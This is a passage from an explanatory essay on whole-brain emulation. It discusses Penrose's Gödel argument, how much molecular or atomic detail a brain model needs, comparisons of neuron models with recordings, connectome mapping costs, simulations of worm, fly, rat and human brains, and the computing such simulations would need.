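3. If F proved G, then G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F is reliable, it does not prove G, and G is true.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. They have therefore established something that F cannot.
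5. The same would happen with any other set of rules, so no computer can do everything that mathematicians do.

Penrose's formal conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) is only that mathematicians do not find truths by a method they could know to be sound. But as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) explains, Penrose applies the argument to understanding in general, including what looks like simple common sense.

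The main problem is that mathematicians can see that G is true only if they know that F is reliable. Otherwise, they can show only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. Mathematicians may have good reason to trust F when it is a simple set of rules. But if F is a program that simulates a mathematician's brain, its rules would describe the movements of atoms or the firing of neurons, and nobody could tell from them whether the simulated mathematician would ever assert something false.

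A simulated mathematician would certainly make mistakes, because real ones do. Aaronson asks why the machine should have to be infallible when no mathematician, and perhaps not even the whole mathematical community, has ever been. The limit from Gödel's theorem does not apply to a program that sometimes makes mistakes. Aaronson also points out that people face the same limit. Penrose cannot consistently affirm the sentence "Penrose will never affirm this statement", though other people, or a computer program, can easily recognize that it is true.

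*Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* objects that Gödel's result concerns what mathematicians can prove from stated rules, but Penrose needs a result about what a person can come to know through the physical workings of a brain, which Gödel did not prove. *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* argues that the theorem Penrose uses covers only programs that run without contact with the outside world. Intelligent beings constantly exchange information with their surroundings. Penrose answered that an interactive program can be turned into one that runs alone, but the paper argues that the new program loses some of the original's abilities.

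Aaronson thinks the argument does establish a weaker claim, that anyone who has an AI's code can show that the AI is following instructions, however intelligent it seems. But they don't need Gödel's theorem for this, because they can check that the code predicts the AI's answers.

Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that no computer can simulate. According to Aaronson, the best evidence Penrose offers is the mathematician Andrei Markov's proof that no algorithm can always decide whether two four-dimensional shapes are equivalent, meaning that one can be stretched and bent into the other. Some attempts at a quantum theory of gravity add up contributions from all possible four-dimensional shapes, so the physicists Robert Geroch and James Hartle speculated that Markov's result might matter to physics. This speculation is far from showing that anything in nature is non-computable,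 let alone anything in a neuron.

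## Is atomic detail needed at all?

If thinking involves no long-lived quantum coherence and nothing that a computer cannot calculate, an accurate atom-by-atom model would be sufficient, but it might contain far more detail than a brain's behaviour depends on. Whether it does depends on scale separation, which lets someone predict a system's large-scale behaviour without tracking its smaller parts individually. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that scale separation is possible when processes in the system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed, so that the large, slow ones do not depend on the details of the small, fast ones.

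Some systems can be predicted without tracking their smallest parts. In a laser, atoms exchange energy with an oscillating electromagnetic field, and the light forms patterns called modes. A physicist can predict how each mode grows or fades without following any of the atoms. Similarly, the voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but anything above one level counts as a 1 and anything below another counts as a 0, so an emulator can work with the bits and ignore the exact voltages.

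Sandberg and Bostrom give turbulence as an example of a system without scale separation. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, with no gap in size at which a simulation can safely stop. But simulating turbulence does not normally require modelling atoms. In water, friction smooths out eddies smaller than a fraction of a millimetre, and below that size the molecules matter only through averages such as density and viscosity. A system can therefore lack scale separation over a wide range of sizes and still have it between that range and the atomic scale.

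A nerve impulse in the brain lasts about a millisecond, which is 10^11 times as long as the fastest atomic vibrations. Other processes take place between these two timescales. Parts of proteins shift over nanoseconds to microseconds, and ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond. Enzymes alter synapses more slowly, over seconds to minutes, and changes in gene activity take minutes to hours. Because the processes are spread across this whole range, a modeller cannot decide how much detail to include from the difference in speed alone.

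Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at least one suitable cut-off exists between the atoms and the whole brain. Without one, they write, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible. They also list the atomic scale as a likely but computationally demanding cut-off, and the atomic-scale route relies on it.

### What could replace the molecules

Suppose that two kinds of molecule, A and B, react when they meet. A molecular simulation follows each molecule until it hits a partner. Chemists usually use the law of mass action instead:

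rate = k[A][B]

Here [A] and [B] are concentrations and k is a measured constant. The law works well when the molecules mix freely and there are many of them, because the random variation in a count of N molecules is only about √N.

A cell body of one picolitre (a trillionth of a litre) contains about 600,000 molecules of a substance at a concentration of one micromole per litre, and that number varies randomly by about 0.1 per cent. Most of the synapses that excite a neuron are on dendritic spines, tiny bulges with a volume of about 10^−16 litres. At the same concentration, a spine contains only 60 molecules, and the number varies by 13 per cent. Free calcium in a resting neuron is about a tenth as concentrated, so a spine contains around six free calcium ions.

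Concentrations are a poor description of six ions, but a program can count whole molecules instead of simulating atoms. It uses random numbers to decide when the next reaction happens. If some molecules are tethered or crowded together, the program can divide the spine into regions or adjust the reaction rates.

A bolder simplification would replace the chemistry of signalling at a synapse with a short formula. In the simplest form of a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, each synapse has a stock of neurotransmitter, x, which is 1 when full. An impulse uses up a fraction u of the stock, so the signal is proportional to ux. The stock falls to x(1 − u) and then recovers from this new value, x₀, according to

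x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−t/τ)

If u is 0.5, τ is 800 milliseconds and impulses arrive every 50 milliseconds, the second signal is 53 per cent as strong as the first and the third is 31 per cent as strong. Real synapses often weaken in this way. The formula replaces all the proteins that store, release and recycle neurotransmitter with two constants and one changing number, but it covers only changes that fade within seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a handful of changing numbers per synapse would reproduce most of what experimenters had observed, but they were unsure whether learning would require the full chemistry.

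| What the model leaves out | What it uses instead | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms within molecules | Reaction rates for each kind of molecule | Proteins with too many different forms to list |
| Positions of molecules | Concentrations | Spaces with very few molecules |
| Synaptic chemistry | A few numbers per synapse | Long-term learning |
| Single neurons | Average activity of a group | Decisions that depend on one neuron |

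### Evidence for leaving detail out

Cells constantly break down and replace their proteins. Most brain proteins last for days or weeks, though some structural ones last for months or years. People remember events for decades, so few memories can depend on particular atoms staying where they are. A pattern of molecules could still last if each new molecule took on the state of its neighbours. This turnover is therefore much stronger evidence against the need for atomic detail than against the need for molecular detail.

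Synapses in the cortex are also unreliable, and often release no neurotransmitter when an impulse arrives. People can think despite this, so a model does not have to predict each release. But the probability of release differs between synapses and changes with experience, and a model with the wrong probabilities would process signals incorrectly.

Recovery after brain activity has stopped gives more specific evidence. Memories can survive several minutes without blood flow. They can also survive cortical spreading depression, in which a wave of electrical silence crosses the cortex and displaces ions and neurotransmitters. In the 1970s, surgeons treating severe liver failure briefly replaced nearly all of a patient's blood with a cold salt solution, and reported recoveries without neurological damage.

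Long-term memories evidently do not depend on the exact arrangement of small, mobile molecules. But proteins and membranes mostly stay in place through all these events, so their arrangement may matter a great deal. These events are evidence about what a scan has to record, which is different from what a model has to calculate. For example, a model needs sodium ions to produce nerve impulses, even if a scan does not have to record their positions.

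### Evidence for putting detail in

The experiments in which stimulating one neuron influenced a decision are good evidence against models that represent only the average activity of large groups of neurons. But they don't support modelling anything smaller than a neuron, because the experimenters changed the firing of a whole cell.

The small numbers of molecules at synapses are a more direct reason to include chemistry. Some sets of reactions have two stable states and could work as memory switches. CaMKII, an enzyme common at synapses, may form such a switch because once enough of its units carry phosphate groups, they can keep adding phosphate to one another. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that such reactions can be stable in large volumes but unstable below about a femtolitre (10^−15 litres), and a typical spine has a smaller volume than that. Real synapses probably avoid this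 problem by joining proteins into complexes or attaching them to membranes. A model might have to represent the complexes, though perhaps only through their statistics.

Genes are an even clearer case of small numbers. A cell has two copies of most genes, and a few proteins attaching to the DNA can switch a copy on or off. Averages don't work for such small numbers, but a model can treat each copy as a switch that flips at random times. Because gene activity changes slowly, this part of the model can use much longer time steps.

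The number of forms a protein can take is a harder problem. A protein with ten sites that can each carry a phosphate group has 2^10, or 1,024, possible forms. If many of these behaved differently, a model might need a separate record for every protein molecule. The chemistry of learning involves about 200 known substances, although Sandberg and Bostrom note that many may perform the same few basic functions.

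Drugs and gene variants show that small molecular changes can affect the mind. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories, and some antidepressants alter how people process emotion. A single amino acid difference in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, has been linked to differences in thinking, though the effect is small and studies disagree about it. Yet some people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue. This suggests that moment-to-moment signalling tolerates a lot of damage, while learning and mood are more sensitive to chemistry.

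None of this requires simulating atoms. A benzodiazepine makes one family of ion channels open more readily in response to a neurotransmitter, and a model with ion channels can represent this by changing one number. A gene variant alters every copy of the protein in the same way, so a single new reaction rate may be enough. The modeller does need to know the right number, whereas an atomic simulation would in principle produce the drug's effect without anyone having measured it.

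Neurons can also influence one another outside synapses, for example when neurotransmitter leaks away and reaches a distant cell. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, in the book excerpt published by Scientific American, suggests that if such signals proved critical, a map of connections might not be enough and modellers might have to simulate atoms. But there are several levels of detail between a connection map and atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom propose dividing the space between cells into a grid of cubes and tracking concentrations in each cube. With cubes ten micrometres wide, a 1.4-litre brain would need 1.4 × 10^12 of them, far fewer than its 10^26 atoms.

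### Neuron models compared with recordings

Neuroscientists can test models of different detail by injecting the same electric current into a real neuron and a simulated one. One of the simplest models is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, in which the voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = V₀ − V + RI

where V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the injected current, R is the cell's resistance and τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the model records an impulse and resets the voltage. It has no ion channels and no dendrites.

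Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of 1952 includes the currents that produce the impulse. The sodium current, for example, is

I = g m³h (V − E)

where g is the conductance with every sodium channel open, m³h is the fraction that are open, and E is the voltage at which the current stops. Separate equations describe how m and h respond to voltage. The model reproduced the nerve impulse in squid 46 years before anyone published the atomic structure of a potassium channel. This is strong evidence for scale separation in electrical signalling. Each channel opens and closes at random, but if half of 10,000 channels are open on average, the fraction varies by only about half a percentage point. With 100 channels it varies by five points, and a model may have to include the randomness.

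Even the simplest models predict a neuron's impulses surprisingly well. *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* fitted such models to recordings from the Allen Cell Types Database. With a naturally varying current, the basic version explained a median of 70.2 per cent of the variance in the timing of impulses, and more complex versions did better. *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics* added one mechanism, a threshold that responds to the recent voltage, without any molecular detail. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this raised the match between predicted and recorded impulses in six neurons from 0.76 to 0.83, or from 0.49 to 0.75 with different training data.

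More detailed models are not automatically more accurate. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 37 inhibitory neurons from the human cortex. The models included each cell's branching shape and ion channels, and an automated search had fitted about 60 versions to most of the neurons. The models still differed from the recordings by 13 to 24 per cent in voltage, depending on the type of neuron, and by 35 to 50 per cent in the number of impulses. Some of this difference reflects real variation, because the same neuron can respond differently to the same current, and only one or two recordings per cell were available for comparison.

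Ghafourpour and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate the detailed models. For the neuron type whose selected features they list, the network received the current and six measured features of the cell, such as its resting voltage. Its voltages differed from the detailed models' by less than 3 per cent and its impulse counts by 12 to 19 per cent, and it ran up to 3,640 times faster. So a rule that needs much less computation can replace most of the electrical detail, at least for steady currents and the voltage at the cell body. The experiment did not test learning or signals arriving at thousands of synapses.

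*BrainFuse* (2026) describes a test with 639 synapses, in which a cell body modeled with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations reproduced more of the impulses from a detailed neuron simulation than an integrate-and-fire one did. Because the target was a simulation, the result doesn't show which model is closer to a living cell.

Different mixtures of ion channels can produce nearly the same impulses, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* presents a method for finding such mixtures. Degeneracy is encouraging for coarse models because a neuron's behaviour does not depend on one exact mixture. It also means that researchers cannot tell from recordings of impulses which mixture a neuron has, and two neurons that behave alike might respond differently to a drug. *How to train your neuron* warns that detailed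 models fitted to too little data can make wrong predictions under new conditions. Better fitting software, such as *Jaxley*, speeds up the search for parameters but cannot supply missing measurements.

Detail is most useful when a model has to predict something new. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) fitted models that included ion channels to recordings from dense electrode arrays. The models predicted responses to combinations of electrical stimuli they had not been fitted to, which purely statistical models could not do without training on such combinations. The fitted models were least accurate about how long each neural impulse lasted. They were accurate enough for the stimuli tested, but the researchers expect the error to matter for electrical pulses of varying width.

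Simulations of circuits give a similar result. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a model of 45,000 neurons in the part of a mouse's cortex that processes vision. An extremely simplified version still performed satisfactorily on many measures, although its numbers matched experiments less closely. The rules for which neurons connect, and how strongly, were critical.

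These studies support scale separation for electrical signals over seconds. They do not establish how much chemistry a model needs to learn for years as a person does. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation whose synapses never changed to resemble a severely confused person who could not form new memories.

### Knowledge or computing

An atomic simulation uses measurement and computing in place of knowledge of how neurons work. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, simulating ion channels and voltages instead of single molecules reduces the computing required from 10^43 to 10^22 FLOP/s. But researchers then have to discover the rules for every important kind of channel, synapse and neuron, including how they change.

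An atomic simulation needs its enormous computer for every second of every brain it simulates, whereas researchers have to discover a rule for how neurons behave only once and can then use it for anyone whose brain follows it. Seung hopes that neurons of the same type behave alike, so that one model per type would be enough and only the connectome would be unique to each person. The work on human neurons suggests that a scan would also have to record something about each neuron besides its type. Ghafourpour and colleagues found that two features were enough to tell apart the models of a single cell, but when they used only those two for a whole type, the error in one measure of impulse timing nearly tripled.

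Researchers need a working model before they can remove parts to see which ones matter, so early emulations might need more detail than later ones. That justifies starting a level or two lower than seems necessary, but not starting with atoms.

### Deriving the rules from small simulations

A hybrid approach would simulate small pieces of the brain at the molecular level to find the rules for a coarser model. Zanichelli and colleagues think this indirect role is the most likely one for molecular dynamics in brain emulation. For example, an atomic simulation of an ion channel could show how ions pass through it, and a neuron model could then use the resulting rate for every channel of that kind.

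The most valuable rules would be those for learning, and the natural place to look for them is a single dendritic spine. But a purely atomic simulation of even one spine would take too long. A supercomputer can handle the spine's water, which alone contains about 10^10 atoms, but simulating one minute would take 6 × 10^16 femtosecond steps, or nearly two million years at 1,000 steps a second.

A practical version would therefore work in stages:

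1. Use experiments and atomic simulations to find how fast each protein moves, binds and reacts.
2. Simulate the spine with each protein as a single particle that drifts at random and reacts at those rates.
3. Repeat this for many patterns of impulses and record how the strength of the synapse changes.
4. Fit a short formula to the results, and use it at all similar synapses in the brain model.

In 2025, Bartol and colleagues ran a simulation like the second stage. It followed about 1,000 molecules in a spine whose shape came from electron microscopy, as CaMKII units added phosphate to one another. Simulating ten seconds of the spine's activity took roughly 2,400 processor-core hours. Simulating learning, which takes minutes to hours, would multiply the computing by 100 to 1,000, and including the other important reactions might multiply it by another 10 to 100.

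A rough estimate from 2026 extends these figures and compares them with laboratory work in which researchers would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules under a microscope.

| | Laboratory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one measurement | $30 to $100 | $20,000 to $2 million |
| Cost of a million measurements | About $100 million | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
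| What each one records | Molecules at one moment | Every molecule throughout |
| Delay before starting | One to three months, while neurons mature | None |

By this estimate, a simulation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as an experiment on grown neurons, although the price ranges behind it allow ratios from 200 to nearly 70,000. The estimate also assumes that programmers can adapt the software to graphics chips, which they have not yet done. A simulation yields more information because it records the whole process, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments. This would narrow the cost gap but probably not close it. Better algorithms could make simulations much cheaper, while neurons will still take months to grow.

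Nobody knows how many measurements the rules would require. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rule, but the number could exceed 100 million if the rules depend heavily on circumstances. Simulations cannot include a protein that nobody has identified, and rates measured in a test tube may be wrong for a crowded dendritic spine. Researchers would have to check the results in the laboratory anyway. For now, it makes sense to do most of the measuring there and use simulation for events that no instrument can follow.

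### Finding a sufficient level

The hybrid method offers one way to test scale separation. A researcher could start many simulations of a spine with the same concentrations and synaptic strength but different molecular positions. If the synapses then changed in statistically the same way, a model could leave the positions out. If not, the researcher could also match another quantity across the simulations, such as the number of CaMKII units carrying phosphate, and repeat the test.

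For a living brain, the equivalent is to model the same circuit at several levels of detail and compare every model with recordings the modellers did not use for fitting. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* shows how to set up such a comparison, with two models of 230,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. One has a core of about 50,000 detailed neurons, while the other uses simple neurons throughout. A level is sufficient for the task being tested if its errors are no larger than the differences between repeated recordings, and the simplest such level is all the task needs. The models should share the same circuit because a coarse model can also fail through faulty wiring or badly measured parameters, which more detail in the neurons would not fix.

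A model can predict ordinary neural activity for the wrong reasons, so that test alone is too easy. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend also testing whether the model predicts the effects of switching neurons on or off, and whether it behaves like the animal when it controls a simulated body. Tests of an emulation should also include drugs that were not used to build the model and learning over days or weeks, where the case for molecular detail is strongest. Atomic detail would be necessary only if models with the right molecules, in the right states and places, still failed where an atomic model succeeded.

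Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy of collecting the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, then finding out which details a model can do without. The answer may not carry over directly to people. Seung notes that the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons of about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons may need its own model. A human brain has vastly more neurons of each type, and its abilities may depend more on how they connect. But a worm lives only a few weeks, so a model that is good enough for a worm could still miss the slow chemistry that keeps a human memory for fifty years.

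## How far has emulation at the level of neurons and synapses come?

Researchers have mapped every neuron and synapse in a few small animals and built working models from the maps. Of these animals, the adult fruit fly has by far the largest nervous system. The best models correctly predict what particular circuits do, but none behaves like the whole animal. No complete map exists for mice or people, although computers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains.

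### Making a connectome

To map a brain with electron microscopes, technicians cut the fixed and stained tissue into slices, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. They photograph every slice, software lines up the images, and an AI program follows each neuron from one image to the next. The program sometimes splits a neuron in two or joins it to a neighbour, so people have to check its work. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. One tracing error can attach the rest of the axon to the wrong cell.

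The estimated cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first connectome, that of a roundworm, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

Electron microscope images show where the synapses are and how big they are. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in one part of the mouse cortex. But the images reveal very little chemistry, and do not show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels a neuron has. They also often miss gap junctions, pores about two nanometres wide that let current pass directly from one neuron to another.

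Expansion microscopy recovers some of this information. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, but if the tissue swells 16-fold, that limit corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original brain. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes can also mark chosen proteins. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this method, which they call LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. They could also mark gap junctions and tell synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it.

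Other groups have marked more than 20 proteins in one specimen. That is far short of the 200 or so substances involved in learning, and researchers have to choose the proteins in advance. The gel can also swell unevenly and distort the tissue. Both kinds of microscopy work only on dead brains, so neither shows how a neuron responds to its inputs or how its synapses change.

A newer technique gives each neuron a molecular barcode, a random combination of proteins that identifies it wherever it appears. Software can then match the pieces of a neuron even when a slice is missing. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, used 18 proteins in mouse hippocampus and made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than single-colour methods. Using 25 proteins would give about 34 million combinations for the human brain's 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million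 neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, and their positions could distinguish some of them.

Getting the barcodes into a human brain is harder. Viruses carry the genes for the proteins into living neurons, and one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. The person would also have to receive the viruses while alive.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

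The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged well enough to trace all its connections is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. *Viewing the brain's nanostructure* (Lopatka, 2024) reports that surgeons had removed it from a patient to reach the source of epileptic seizures underneath. The data fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, but the original release included only 104 fully checked cells. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours checking each neuron. At that rate, checking every neuron in a human brain would take 300 billion hours.

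The time needed for imaging is easier to estimate. The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams and, allowing for interruptions, record up to 200 million points a second. If each point is a cube 10 nanometres wide, a brain of 1.2 litres has 1.2 × 10^21 of them, and one microscope would need

1.2 × 10^21 ÷ (2 × 10^8 per second) = 6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 190,000 years

At the same speed, a scan of atom-sized cubes would take 24 billion years. About 38,000 microscopes could finish a synapse-level scan in five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million to set up and about the same again to maintain, so the microscopes alone would cost $38 billion to $760 billion, including maintenance. The uncompressed images would fill 2 to 2.8 million petabytes, roughly a seventh of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, but software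 can already shrink such images by a factor of up to 128 and still trace the neurons.

Expansion microscopy is slower at present. Using a method called LICONN and a standard laboratory microscope, Tavakoli and colleagues took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records points 56 times as fast but cannot yet resolve fine enough detail. If engineers combined its speed with LICONN's resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, enough microscopes to finish in a year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, excluding staff, chemicals and extra rounds of staining.

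A mouse brain, about 2,400 times smaller than a human one, is the obvious next step. According to an Asimov Press essay, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, checking the tracing would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. According to the same essay, it could now be done in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google AI tool that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives a more cautious estimate of another 10 to 15 years.

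The lower price is plausible for the checking. At PATHFINDER's speed, checking a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If each hour needed a proofreader paid $10, checking would cost $74 million for a mouse brain and about $180 billion for a human brain. But E11 Bio has demonstrated its barcodes on only about a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and nobody has combined all three methods on a whole mouse brain. Better AI could remove most of the remaining human checking, but the cutting, staining and imaging would still need thousands of machines.

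### Why is there still no faithful worm?

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986. An ordinary computer can easily run a model of that size. Yet according to a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, more than 25 years of attempts have not produced a simulation that behaves like a real worm. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. In the past ten years it has made little progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, mostly for lack of data.

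The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, or how each neuron responds. For decades, researchers could measure these properties only by placing an electrode on each cell, which is practical for about three neurons at once. Many of the worm's neurons also send signals that vary smoothly in strength instead of firing impulses, so a modeller cannot reduce their output to a series of identical pulses.

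Much of the signalling does not follow the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that can drift to neurons with no direct connection to the one that released them. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one by one with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the connectome predicted. White's map also combined several animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age and sex.

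Recordings of neural activity in living worms have improved but remain incomplete. One large set covers about 150 neurons in the head, measured 1.7 times a second for 16 minutes per worm. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even that many recordings might not reveal the correct mechanism, because different models can produce the same activity. Researchers also need to switch individual neurons on and off and see what changes.

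The most complete recent model, BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), has 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, connected to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It moves towards food in the zigzag pattern of a real worm. But the researchers checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings, and they used an optimisation program to choose synapse strengths that reproduced known activity. The model shows that researchers can build a worm-like controller on the real wiring, but it does not recover how a particular worm works.

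The failure to emulate the worm gives good reason to doubt that a connectome is enough. It is weaker evidence against emulation with richer data, since nobody has yet fully measured the wiring, chemistry and activity of the same worm.

### The fruit fly

Work on flies has given better results. In 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Checking it took 33 person-years. Shiu and colleagues used it that year to model more than 127,400 of the neurons.

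Each neuron in their model follows the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The effect of neuron A on neuron B depends on

weight = s × n × W

where n is the number of synapses from A to B, and s is +1 if A's neurotransmitter excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. An earlier AI program had predicted each neuron's transmitter from the images. W is a single number used for every synapse in the brain. The researchers chose it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

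They then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with real flies, mainly in the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The predictions included which neurons respond to a taste and whether activating or silencing a neuron changes behaviour. The model also correctly predicted that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

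The model has only one adjustable number, so the researchers could not have tuned it to fit 164 results separately, and the wiring must account for much of its success. But the 91 per cent figure covers mostly two well-studied circuits and does not measure how closely the whole model resembles a fly. Neurons in the model are silent until someone activates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions and treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals. The news site Futurism gives the accuracy as 95 per cent and applies it to a simulated fly's movements, but the 2024 model had no body.

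### A virtual fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. The company had connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result a copy of a biological brain that was making a body move. The company's later post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the result as "very much a work-in-progress".

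Neuroscientists objected strongly, and some accused the company of misleading people, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. One question was how the brain model could control the body when there seemed to be no model of the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, signals from the brain reach the legs through this cord. Without a model of the cord, other software has to turn those signals into steps, and that software may produce much of what looks lifelike.

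In a preprint two weeks later, researchers used a neural network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A worm has no legs, so convincing movement on its own is very poor evidence that a brain model is correct. A better test would scramble the fly's wiring and check whether the fly still behaves convincingly.

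The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, requires an emulation to reproduce all the relevant behaviours of the original. A simulated brain that is silent at rest and drives only a few behaviours does not meet that standard. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work, is a senior scientist at Eon. He also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, which discloses that he owns shares in the company.

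A newer map should help fill the gap between brain and legs. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the nerve cord. Because it all comes from one animal, a modeller can follow signals from the eyes through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. The map still lacks the chemistry, and nobody recorded the activity of all those neurons while the fly was alive. Such recordings are difficult because air-filled tubes in a fly's brain scatter light.

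Because young zebrafish are transparent, they may be the first vertebrates with both a connectome and activity recordings of most of their neurons. For the ZAPBench benchmark, researchers recorded about 70,000 of one fish's roughly 100,000 neurons for two hours. In a September 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the same fish's connectome within about a year. The recordings measure activity only once a second, so they miss individual nerve impulses.

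### Models of mouse and human brains

The larger models of mammalian brains rely mostly on guesses about the wiring. The Swiss Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, with realistic branches and ion channels, and 14.2 billion synapses. Its software placed copies of known neuron shapes in a virtual piece of cortex, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density matched experiments. Real neurons may connect more selectively. The model also replaces input from the rest of the brain with artificial noise.

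In 2021, Yamazaki's group in Japan simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on 82,944 nodes of a supercomputer. The simulation reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a scene, but ran 578 times slower than real time.

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai have come closest to simulating a whole human brain. In 2024 they simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Asimov Press reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and that the wiring came from MRI scans of one of the researchers. The scans divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each containing nearly two million neurons on average, so the simulation could not copy individual connections. Its neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth as many as real neurons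 have.

The researchers adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of a person looking at pictures. The simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Since such scans average over huge numbers of neurons, many incorrect circuits could produce the same match. The work is good evidence that computers can handle the number of neurons in a human brain, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a correctly wired model would think.

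| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 2024 | 136 of about 300 | Connectome, with fitted strengths | Neural activity and crawling |
| Fly, 2024 | 127,400 of about 140,000 | Connectome | 164 experimental results |
| Rat cortex, 2024 | 4.2 million | Overlap of neuron shapes | Activity in living animals |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | Statistical rules from anatomy | Firing rates and an eye reflex |
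| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | MRI and other brain scans | Brain scans and picture ratings |

Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University and the University of Warwick says current models reproduce selected features of an individual's brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* reports on a 2026 review he worked on, which argues that the accuracy of such copies depends on how much of a living brain researchers can measure, as well as on computing power.

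### How much computing would a human brain need?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed to run a moderately detailed model. The model divides each neuron into five compartments, so its branches can process signals separately, and uses Hodgkin and Huxley's equations in each compartment. Its synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use. Running a human brain this way in real time would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98 per cent of it for synapses. That would require about 210,000 H100 chips, roughly the number xAI was planning for a single AI cluster in 2024. The atomic-scale route would need nearly 10^24 times as much computing.

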